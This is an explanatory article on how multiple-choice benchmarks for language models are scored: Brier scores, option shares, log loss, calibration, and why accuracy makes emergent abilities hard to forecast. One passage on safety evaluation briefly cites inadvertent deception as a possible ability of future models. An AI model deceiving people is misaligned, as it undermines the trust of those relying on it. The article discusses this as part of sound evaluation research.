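# Brier Scores, Probability on Wrong Answers, and the Prediction of Language Model Capabilities

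## How multiple-choice benchmarks are scored, and what is meant by emergence

Language models are programs that assign probabilities to text. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple choice. The main result is usually accuracy, the fraction of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Accuracy ignores the size of the probabilities, so a model that gives 45% to a wrong option and 37% to the correct one scores zero on that question, the same as a model that gives the correct option almost no probability.

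Finer scores keep some of the information that accuracy discards. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities for all the options are from 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong ones. Such scores might show progress that accuracy hides. They might also warn of a jump, in which a small increase in scale produces a result far outside the forecast from smaller models. Whether they do either depends on how evaluators turn a model's probabilities into a published number, and on what researchers mean when they call an ability emergent.

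### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Free text is hard to grade because people can word the same answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). Multiple choice avoids this problem because each question has one correct option and a short list of wrong ones.

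Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on this subject:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.
- ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) consists of school science questions, nearly all with four options, in an Easy and a Challenge set.
- BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, some multiple choice and some with written answers.

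Multiple choice also lets evaluators score a model that writes nothing at all. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The evaluation software feeds in the question, appends one of the options, and reads off the probability of each of that option's tokens in turn. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the option's log-likelihood. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write this as follows, where x is the question and aᵢ is the i-th option:

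log-likelihood(aᵢ) = log P(token 1 | x) + log P(token 2 | x, token 1) + …

The result is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, set out the steps from there to accuracy:

1. Raw probability (their p-Vocab) = exp(log-likelihood). This is the option's probability among all the text the model could produce.
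2. Option share (their p-Choices) = the option's raw probability ÷ the sum of the raw probabilities of all the listed options. The shares add up to 1.
3. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer. The question scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is not, and accuracy is the average over questions.

A constructed question with four options shows the arithmetic.

| Option | Log-likelihood | Raw probability | Option share |
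|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −4.0 | 0.0183 | 0.367 |
| Wrong, first | −3.8 | 0.0224 | 0.448 |
| Wrong, second | −5.0 | 0.0067 | 0.135 |
| Wrong, third | −6.0 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |

The raw probabilities add up to only about 0.05. The other 95% goes to text that is not on the list, and the second step removes it. A model that was guessing would give each option a share of 0.25. This model gives the correct answer a larger share than that, but it gives the first wrong option an even larger one, so its accuracy on this question is zero.

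If a smaller model had given the correct option −6.0, with everything else the same, its share for that option would have been about 0.07. Going from −6.0 to −4.0 makes the correct answer more than seven times as probable and raises its share to 0.37, but the score for the question stays at 0. A further increase to −3.7 raises the share only to 0.44, but it changes the score to 1. The score also changes to 1 if the first wrong option falls from −3.8 to −4.2 while the correct one stays at −4.0, even though the correct answer has not become any more probable.

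The score on a single question therefore always flips abruptly between wrong and right. Different questions can flip at different scales, so accuracy on a benchmark of thousands of questions rises sharply only if many of them flip within the same narrow range of scales.

 

How much this matters in practice depends on how good the models are. Earlier studies of reliable evaluation had mostly examined one choice of set-up at a time. Qian and colleagues compared whole set-ups, using 26 small models of 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They preferred set-ups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. In pairwise comparisons between set-ups that differed in only one choice, the probability of the correct option taken by itself was the better choice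 93% of the time and accuracy 6%. On three larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%. Three models are a small sample, and the team calls the difference suggestive. It also warns that a steady score can still measure something narrow. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because accuracy is least useful when models score near chance, and anyone hoping for early warning has to look at models in that range.

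### Scoring the letter or scoring the text

Evaluators use two main formats for multiple-choice questions. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options under the labels A to D, and the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters. In the full-text format, the prompt holds only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of each option's text as a continuation. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, gives an example of both, using an ARC question on what mainly makes up the Earth's core. The letter format compares "A", "B", "C" and "D" after the list, while the full-text format compares "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" after the word "Answer:". Some evaluators also use a hybrid, which lists the options without labels and scores their text.

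Full-text scoring tends to favor short options, because every extra token lowers the log-likelihood. Evaluators correct for this by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters or tokens, or by subtracting the log-likelihood that the option has without the question. Qian and colleagues note that exponentiating a corrected score no longer gives the model's own probability. Shares computed with and without a correction are also not comparable.

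The choice of format can affect scores more than the choice of model. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that average accuracy across 22 models on MMLU was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with full text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full text. Guessing gives 25% on both benchmarks. The format can also change the size of the gap between two models. When Biderman and colleagues tested models on ARC's Challenge set, Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by about 10 points with full text and by about 46 with letters.

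Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on MMLU throughout its training. When scored on answer letters, it stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then began to climb and eventually passed its full-text score. The full-text score had given a usable signal from much earlier. When the letter score began to rise, the model seems to have learned mostly how to match an answer to its letter, though on a plot of that score alone it would appear to have suddenly acquired knowledge of 57 subjects.

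Both formats require access to the model's probabilities and suit base models, which have learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models further after pretraining, describes log-likelihood scoring as more common during pretraining and checking written answers as standard afterwards. The multilingual benchmark *Global PIQA* (2025) follows the same division. Many commercial services do not expose the probabilities, which is one reason most direct experiments with finer scores use open base models from 2022 to 2024.

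### Compute and scaling laws

"Scale" usually means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A standard approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula leaves out part of the computation used to relate tokens to one another, which is small for typical models. For OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. Models of very different sizes can take similar amounts of computation to train. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla had 70 billion, but Chinchilla was trained on about four times as many tokens,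 and both took around 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Compute predicts one quantity very well. Pretraining loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token on general text, so a lower loss means better prediction of the next token. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give the usual form of the relationship:

loss ≈ α × compute^(−β) + γ

Here γ is a floor that more compute does not lower, α sets the height of the curve above it, and β sets how fast the curve falls. If β were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the remaining distance to the floor. Because this proportion stays the same, developers can fit the curve to small training runs and predict the loss of a larger one. According to Wei and colleagues, such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast. Truong and colleagues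 note that accuracy can jump while the probability of the correct option improves more predictably.

### The 2022 definition of emergence

Wei and colleagues call these jumps emergent, defining an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They describe emergence as both sharp and unpredictable. Performance stays near random up to some critical scale, then rises well above random, and nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

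In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a BIG-bench arithmetic task until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. In another, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on MMLU, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better.

The evidence that these jumps are sharp is weaker than it looks in the plots. The MMLU result for the Gopher family compares a model of 7.1 billion parameters with one of 280 billion, which was trained with about 43 times as much compute. A gradual improvement over that range would look like a jump because the plot has no model in between. "Near random" also has no fixed cut-off. Two members of the team sorted the BIG-bench tasks into emergent and not emergent by hand and kept the labels they agreed on. The scale at which an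 ability emerges can also differ between model families. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's earlier LaMDA had stayed near chance, although both were larger and trained with more compute.

Whether a rise was unpredictable depends on what the forecaster extrapolates. In 2022, Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA. Among the smaller models, the usual scores stayed close to random, but the loss on the correct answers kept improving as the models grew. They added that the loss curves offered no straightforward way to predict when the scores would rise sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors went further in 2023 and argued that emergence is largely an artefact of scoring.

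### Why an unforeseen ability matters

Developers commit large sums to a training run based on the results of smaller runs. They can use a forecast of the loss to choose a design, but not to determine what the finished model will be able to do. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that loss is hard to translate into effects on jobs or harm to society, which governments and economists want to anticipate. They also cite OpenAI's view, from its work on GPT-4, that knowing a model's capabilities before training would improve decisions about safety and deployment.

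The problem is more pressing for safety evaluators, who must decide which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards to have ready. Wei and colleagues name inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might appear only in future models. If every existing model scores at chance on a test for such an ability, evaluators cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model is far from having the ability or already gives the correct answers only slightly less probability than the leading wrong ones.

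Experts have misinterpreted flat benchmark scores before. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had the same basic kind of architecture and used about eight times the compute, later scored above chance.

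## What the Brier score measures

Meteorologists argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts. A recurring complaint was that forecasters could raise their grades by writing down something other than what they expected to happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for forecasts stated as probabilities that he thought would remove this temptation. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his first examples were forecasts of rain or no rain, but his formula covers any list of outcomes of which exactly one occurs. A multiple-choice question fits that description, with the option shares as the forecast:

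Brier score = (1/N) × Σ over questions Σ over options (share − truth)²

N is the number of questions, and the truth is 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other. A perfect model scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, for a model that puts all its probability on a wrong option on every question. The correct option and that wrong option each add 1 to the score, because the probability on each is off by 1.

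For the four-option question worked through in the background section, the sum is

(0.367 − 1)² + 0.448² + 0.135² + 0.050² ≈ 0.62.

A model that gave each option 0.25 would score 0.75, so this model, at 0.62, did better than guessing even though its answer was wrong. The smaller model, which gave the correct option a log-likelihood of −6.0, scores 1.34. The model that gave it −3.7 and answered correctly scores 0.49. Most of the improvement, from 1.34 to 0.62, comes before the answer changes, which is why people looking for early warning like the score.

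### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier's paper lists ten forecasts, and rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart, and so gave the same forecast every time, would have done best with a 30% chance of rain, scoring 0.42. A constant 20% would have scored 0.44. By the same formula, a forecaster who predicted no rain with certainty every time would have scored 0.60, despite naming the more likely outcome on every occasion. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, because the forecasters could to some extent tell the wet occasions from the dry ones.

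The general argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcomes have probabilities q₁, q₂, … and reports p₁, p₂, … instead. The Brier score that the forecaster should expect is

Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² + (1 − Σ qⱼ²).

The second part depends only on the forecaster's beliefs, so the report does not affect it. The first part is zero if the report matches those beliefs and positive otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper.

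Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who thinks option B is slightly more likely than the rest can report 26% or 99% for B and expect the same accuracy. The average probability assigned to the correct option is continuous but not proper. A forecaster who believes that four options have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% expects an average of 0.28 from reporting those numbers and 0.40 from putting everything on the first option.

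Properness matters because evaluators use scores to compare models, not because a base model might hedge its probabilities to please an evaluator. Under an improper score, one model can rank above another that knows just as much only because it is more confident.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A model can lower its Brier score by learning more about the questions or by becoming more realistic about what it already knows. Forecasters separate the two with a decomposition that goes back to *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) and that, according to Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, has become a standard method in forecast verification:

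Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the test. It is the score a forecaster would get by predicting each outcome's overall frequency every time, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared frequencies. In Brier's rain example, it is 0.42. On a test where A, B, C and D are each correct a quarter of the time, it is 0.75.

To find the other two terms, an evaluator groups the questions on which the model gave the same shares and counts how often each option was correct in each group. Resolution is the average squared distance between these frequencies and the overall ones, so it is large if the model's shares separate questions with different answers. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the group frequencies and the shares themselves. Much of the literature calls this term reliability, although a lower value is better. Brier's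 own forecasters showed some resolution in a series of 85 forecasts, since rain was more common when they gave it a higher probability. They also showed some calibration error, since it rained only about half the time when they gave it a probability of 80% or more.

Four constructed models show how the terms combine on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options. For each of the last two models, the option given the highest probability is correct 70% of the time, and each of the other three is correct 10% of the time.

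| Model | Accuracy | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A a share of 1 every time | 25% | 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Gives every option 0.25 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gives its favorite 0.97 | 70% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gives its favorite 0.70 | 70% | 0.27 | 0 | 0.48 |

The last two models have equal knowledge, and the 0.10 difference between their scores comes entirely from overconfidence. A developer could remove this difference by rescaling the shares, without teaching the model anything new.

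Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes, and showed that a better-informed forecaster always has at least as much resolution. One forecaster is at least as well informed as another if adding suitable random noise to its forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as the other's. The better-informed forecaster can still have a worse total score if its calibration is poor enough. Many pairs can't be ranked by how well informed they are, such as a model that is good at law and bad at physics and another with the opposite strengths.

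The terms are hard to estimate because a language model hardly ever gives the same four shares twice. Evaluators therefore have to group questions with similar shares, and the result depends on the grouping. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* adds that a decomposition computed from a finite sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. Papers on emergence usually plot a single Brier score per model, which does not separate the terms.

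### The guessing baseline and the two conventions

The first two models in the table come from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). A model that always answers A with certainty scores 1.5, and one that always gives every option equal probability scores 0.75, but neither has learned to connect the questions to their answers. A family of models could therefore halve its Brier score just by spreading probability more evenly across the options. On a plot this would look like steady progress, while accuracy would correctly stay at 25%.

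Du and colleagues conclude that 0.75 should count as the level of random guessing and that a decrease is not a real improvement if the score stays above it. The baseline is sound for MMLU, where they found the correct answers evenly distributed over the four letters, but the claim about decreases is too strong as a general rule. A model that is always certain and right half the time scores 1.0, which is worse than guessing, although it has twice the accuracy of a guesser. Such a model must be right more than 62.5% of the time to score below 0.75. A decrease above the baseline can come from better calibration, more knowledge or both, and distinguishing them requires measuring accuracy or decomposing the score. A score below the baseline is easier to interpret because, on a test with evenly distributed answers, a model can average less than 0.75 over many questions only if the probabilities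 it assigns carry some information about which option is correct.

The baseline also depends on how a paper defines the score. Brier added up the squared gaps over the options, and so do Du and colleagues. Other authors divide that sum by the number of options, so for a question with four options, their scores and baseline are a quarter as large.

| Options | Accuracy from guessing | Brier score from guessing, summed | Brier score from guessing, averaged per option |
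|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 |

As the number of options grows, the summed baseline rises and the averaged one falls. A score of 0.25 is no better than guessing on a two-option task under the averaged convention, but it would be very good on a four-option task under the summed one. Papers do not always state which version they use. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) describes the two-outcome case as the mean squared error of the predicted probability, which is half of Brier's sum. Du and colleagues infer from the size of the published numbers that the scores in that paper are averages per option, and use the lower baselines to dispute its result for LaMDA.

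The sign convention also varies between papers. Gneiting and Raftery negate the Brier score so that higher is better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature treats lower as better.

A skill score can remove these differences. Gneiting and Raftery define it as the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the largest possible improvement. With guessing as the reference, it is 1 − (Brier score ÷ guessing baseline), so guessing scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The worked question scores 0.17 under both conventions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score. A constant reference score such as 0.75 avoids this problem, because dividing by a constant only rescales the score. The problem can arise if the reference depends on the outcomes in the test itself.

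### How the wrong options enter

The correct option adds (1 − share)² to a question's score, and each wrong option adds the square of its own share. Because of the squaring, a given amount of probability on the wrong options adds least to the score when it is spread evenly over them and most when one of them has all of it. The table shows several ways of answering a four-option question, with the correct option's share listed first.

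| Option shares | Answer | From the correct option | From the wrong options | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | tie | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 | right | 0.360 | 0.120 | 0.48 |
| 0.40 / 0.60 / 0 / 0 | wrong | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.72 |
| 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.33 / 0 | right | 0.436 | 0.218 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 / 0.55 / 0 / 0 | wrong | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.61 |

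In the second and third rows, the correct option has the same share, 0.40. If the remaining 0.60 is spread evenly over the wrong options, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If one wrong option has all of the remaining share, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.72. Here the even spread is better by both accuracy and the Brier score, for which lower is better.

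Accuracy and the Brier score disagree in the last two rows. The model that puts 0.34 on the correct option answers correctly, by a margin of one percentage point, and scores 0.65. The model that puts 0.45 on it answers incorrectly but gets a better score, 0.61. This is reasonable for measuring how much probability a model puts on the correct option, but awkward for anyone who needs to predict which answers will be right.

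The Brier score and accuracy can disagree only to a limited extent on a single question. If the answer is wrong, the leading wrong option has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the score is at least 0.5. If the answer is right, no option has more probability than the correct one, so with four options the score is at most 0.75. A score below 0.5 therefore means the answer is right, and a score above 0.75 means it is wrong. Between these values the answer can be either, and the worked question, at 0.62, is in this range.

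Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, regard such reversals as a defect that can lead developers to select the wrong model. They propose versions of the Brier score and log loss with an added penalty for wrong answers. This may well be an improvement for choosing between finished classifiers, but it brings back the original difficulty for studying emergence, because a penalty that applies only to wrong answers makes the score change abruptly when the answer switches between wrong and right.

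### The target-conditioned Brier score

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drop the wrong options' terms instead. They see no reason to assume in advance that one way of dividing probability among wrong answers shows more ability than another. Their target-conditioned Brier score treats all the wrong options as a single class and uses only the correct option's share:

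target-conditioned Brier score = −(1/N) × Σ over questions (1 − correct share)²

Because of the minus sign, higher scores are better, and they range from −1 to 0. "Conditioned" means that the formula uses a share of the total probability on the listed options rather than the raw probability. Guessing evenly among four options gives −0.5625, and the worked question gives −0.40. Wu and Lo use this score to sort questions by difficulty and to forecast jumps in accuracy.

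Their rationale has some merit. Suppose one model assigns 0.50 to the correct option, 0.50 to one wrong option and zero to the other two. Another also assigns 0.50 to the correct option but spreads the rest evenly over the three wrong ones. The first model's ordinary Brier score is worse, at 0.50 against 0.33, although it is arguably closer to identifying the answer because it has eliminated two wrong options. The target-conditioned score is −0.25 for both.

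However, the variant ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, which can affect accuracy. With four options, a probability above 0.5 on the correct option guarantees a right answer, and one below 0.25 guarantees a wrong answer. Between those values, the answer depends on how the rest is divided. The two models in the earlier table that put 0.40 on the correct option have the same target-conditioned score, −0.36, but one answers correctly and the other doesn't.

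The variant is also not proper when there are more than two options. If a forecaster again believes the probabilities are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, reporting them gives an expected target-conditioned score of −0.528. Reporting 57% for the first option and a little over 14% for each of the others gives −0.514, which is better. The variant therefore favors some overconfidence, and a small gain on it could come from more concentrated probabilities rather than more knowledge. With two options the variant is proper, because it is half the ordinary Brier score with the sign reversed.

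### Comparison with log loss

Log loss, also called the logarithmic score, is the average of −ln(correct share). Lower is better, and a uniform guess over four options scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The worked question scores 1.00. Log loss depends only on the correct share, as the target-conditioned score does, so both models with 0.40 on the correct option score 0.92. Log loss is strictly proper, which the target-conditioned score is not.

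Gneiting and Raftery describe a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo about forecasts of continuous quantities. He showed that, under certain regularity conditions, any proper score that depends only on the probability given to what actually happened must be a form of the logarithmic score. Bernardo thought that only this probability should count in judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed, and prefer scores that also give credit for probability placed close to the right value. Most multiple-choice questions have no obvious measure of closeness between options, so this objection is weaker for them.

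Log loss can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. The model that answers correctly with a correct share of 0.34 has a log loss of 1.08, while the one that answers incorrectly with a correct share of 0.45 has a better log loss of 0.80. The target-conditioned score also ranks the wrong answer higher, at −0.30 against −0.44. Any score that depends only on the correct share and improves as that share grows will have the same problem.

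In practice, log loss differs most from both Brier scores when the correct option has almost no probability. If that probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, log loss falls from 9.2 to 4.6, while the correct option's term in the Brier score only falls from 0.9998 to 0.98. An evaluator watching for the first signs of an ability would see this hundredfold improvement clearly in log loss and barely at all in the Brier score. However, this sensitivity also means that a few confident mistakes can dominate the average log loss. In a ten-question average, one question with a probability of 0.0001 on the correct option adds 0.92 to log loss, while no single question can add more than 0.2 to the Brier score.

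Log loss has the same form as pretraining loss, which scaling laws predict well, but log loss computed on option shares can behave very differently from pretraining loss. The logarithm of the correct share is the correct option's log-likelihood minus the logarithm of the total raw probability of all the listed options. If a larger model made every listed option ten times as probable, the correct option's log-likelihood would rise by 2.3, but the option shares would stay the same, and so would log loss, both Brier scores and accuracy.

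## Why downstream scores follow compute less closely than log-likelihood does

A downstream score is a model's result on a particular test, such as its accuracy on ARC, as opposed to its loss on general text. The usual downstream scores for multiple choice all depend on option shares, which don't change when the right and wrong options become more probable by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters in their 2024 study of why benchmark results are hard to predict, published at ICML in 2025. They traced each step from the log-likelihood of the correct option to accuracy, checking how closely the result rose with training compute. The relationship weakened most at the step that brings in the wrong options.

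### One correlation for each question

The study used five families of base models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. The models in each family form a series with increasing compute. Some series consist of finished models of different sizes, and others of checkpoints, which are copies of a single model from different points in its training.

| Series | What differs within the series | Models or checkpoints | Range |
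|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Size | 9 | 14 million to 12 billion parameters |
| Pythia-12B | Training time | 8 | 2 million to 300 billion tokens |
| Cerebras-GPT | Size and training time | 7 | 111 million to 13 billion parameters |
| OLMo-7B | Training time | 7 | 4 billion to 2.4 trillion tokens |
| INCITE-7B | Training time | 6 | 240 billion to 1 trillion tokens |
| Amber, from LLM360 | Training time | 13 | 0 to 1.26 trillion tokens |

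For each question, the team calculated the correlation between compute and the scores of all the models in a series, using three standard measures. A correlation of 1 means the score always rises with compute, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the score always falls. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation considers only the order of the scores, so it equals 1 whenever every increase in compute brings a higher score, however small. Kendall correlation also considers only order, but compares the models two at a time. A benchmark with 1,000 questions yields 1,000 correlations per series for each measure, and the team reported what fraction of them exceeded a threshold such as 0.75.

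A made-up question with two options shows how the correlation with compute can change from one score to the next. The six models are in order of compute.

| Model | Log-likelihood, correct | Log-likelihood, wrong | Share of correct option | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.0 | −9.2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | right |
| 2 | −7.5 | −7.0 | 0.38 | 0.77 | wrong |
| 3 | −6.5 | −6.8 | 0.57 | 0.36 | right |
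| 4 | −5.5 | −5.1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | wrong |
| 5 | −5.0 | −5.1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | right |
| 6 | −4.6 | −5.4 | 0.69 | 0.19 | right |

The log-likelihood of the correct option improves with every model, so its Spearman correlation with compute is 1. The wrong option also becomes much more probable over the series, but unevenly. The correct option's share of their combined probability depends only on the gap between the two log-likelihoods, which is never more than 0.8, while the log-likelihoods themselves rise by about 4. Small irregularities in the wrong option's rise therefore move the share up and down, and the share's correlation with compute is only 0.37. The correlation is 0.21 for right-or-wrong scoring.

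### Where the correlation drops

Schaeffer and colleagues use ARC's Challenge set as their main example. When they scored models by the log-likelihood of the correct option, about 90% of the questions had a Spearman correlation with compute above 0.75 in every model family they examined. Converting log-likelihoods to raw probabilities made no difference, because exponentiation preserves rank order, though it can change a Pearson correlation by making a linear relationship curved. When they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all listed options to get its share, only about 40% of the questions still exceeded 0.75. Converting these shares to Brier scores had little or no effect, but converting them to accuracy reduced the correlations further.

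The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. To compare them, the team summarized each set of correlations in four ways, including the mean and the median, and found the same order for most benchmarks and most model families:

log-likelihood ≥ raw probability > option share ≥ Brier score > accuracy

The team analyzed each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. Adding ARC's two sets and the other ten benchmarks makes 69 sets of questions. If each set counts equally, most of the evidence for this ordering comes from MMLU.

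INCITE was a slight outlier among the model families. The team suspects that its training data contained benchmark questions. Its narrow range of compute may also have contributed. Compute increased only about fourfold between INCITE's first and last checkpoints, compared with 150,000-fold in the Pythia-12B series. INCITE's first checkpoint had also already been trained on 240 billion tokens, so there was less improvement for any score to measure.

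The team also plotted the scores against each other to see which step loses the information. On MathQA, SciQ and MMLU's conceptual physics questions, nearly any raw probability of the correct option could occur with nearly any option share, so the raw probability was a poor guide to how that option compared with the alternatives.

### Why the Brier score does not restore the correlation

The Brier score is computed from the option shares, so it can't use any information lost when the options' probabilities are divided by the listed total. The same is true of log loss on the shares and any other formula applied to them.

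The Brier score does avoid the last step, in which accuracy reduces the shares to right or wrong. Its correlations with compute therefore stay close to those of the shares instead of dropping to those of accuracy. On a two-option question, the Brier score improves exactly when the correct option's share rises, so the two have the same rank correlation with compute, apart from the sign. With more options, the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones, which adds another source of fluctuation.

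Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that even a continuous score doesn't make progress predictable if it compares the correct answer with specific wrong ones. They suggest that developers who want a score that follows scale should use the raw probability of the correct option.

That advice needs some care, because a score can follow compute closely without measuring the ability in question. For example, the number of training tokens correlates perfectly with compute in any series of checkpoints, but it does not measure science knowledge. Early in training, a model learns spelling, grammar and the usual style of an answer, all of which make both right and wrong options more probable. The Pythia-12B series begins after only 2 million tokens, when the model has learned very little, so some of the strong correlation for log-likelihood probably comes from this general learning. Option shares remove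 much of its effect. Part of the drop from 90% to 40% may therefore be the loss of a trend that had little to do with knowing the answers, but the study does not measure how large that part is.

An experiment on training data provides better evidence that raw probabilities are useful. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For pairs of collections, they tested how well different scores of the small models predicted which collection would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. Comparing models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens removes the shared trend with compute. On five of the ten benchmarks, the raw probability of the correct option predicted this better at small scales than accuracy or scores that penalize probability on wrong options.

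On the same five benchmarks, the total raw probability of all the options, right and wrong, also did better, even though it contains no information about which option is correct. So raw probability probably works for small models largely because it measures how well they have learned the relevant kind of text, which later helps them choose the right answer. Scores that penalize the wrong options tended to overtake raw probability as the small models approached the target size.

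*Signal and Noise* (2025) compares the benchmarks' usual scores with the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model had a smaller error with the log-likelihood measure on 73.3% of the benchmarks. This result supports ranking log-likelihood above accuracy, and it is based on actual forecasts rather than correlations. However, a more accurate forecast of log-likelihood does not determine how many questions the model will answer correctly.

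### Whether the fluctuations cancel out

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over hundreds or thousands of questions, as published results do, does not simply cancel the fluctuations on individual questions, where a wrong option may gain too much probability on one question and too little on the next. Accuracy depends on the probability of particular wrong options on particular questions, which is hard to infer from the average probability of wrong options across a benchmark. They conclude that forecasting accuracy requires separate predictions for each question.

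They are right that the shifts do not cancel in the way that errors in a simple sum would. Consider two models on a test with two options per question:

| Model | Share of the wrong option | Average | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 on every question | 0.45 | 100% | 0.41 |
| B | 0.10 on half the questions, 0.80 on the other half | 0.45 | 50% | 0.65 |

The average share is the same, but model A answers every question correctly and model B only half of them. The reason is that accuracy and the Brier score are nonlinear, meaning that the average of the scores differs from the score of the average. For the Brier score, the difference has an exact form:

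average of (share²) = (average share)² + variance of the share

The variance is never negative, so differences between questions always make the Brier score worse than one calculated from the average share. Someone who forecast the average share perfectly and calculated a Brier score from it would get 0.41 for both models, which is off by 0.24 for model B.

If the variance changes gradually as compute increases, the benchmark's average Brier score will still change gradually too. A forecaster can then extrapolate that average without predicting results on individual questions.

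The same applies to accuracy. Suppose a series has seven models, and the chance that a model answers any given question correctly rises in equal steps from 40% for the first to 60% for the last. Right-or-wrong scores on a single question then have a Pearson correlation of about 0.13 with the model's place in the series. If results on different questions are independent, average accuracy over 1,000 such questions has a correlation of about 0.97. A benchmark score can therefore follow a very regular trend even when the correlations on single questions are weak.

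Averaging reduces random error more when there are more questions. With accuracy near 50% and independent results, the typical random error is √(0.25 ÷ number of questions). That is 5 percentage points for 100 questions, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.4 for the 14,042 questions of MMLU. For a single MMLU subject, with about 246 questions on average, it is 3.2 points. This is one reason to expect rougher curves for individual subjects than for the whole benchmark.

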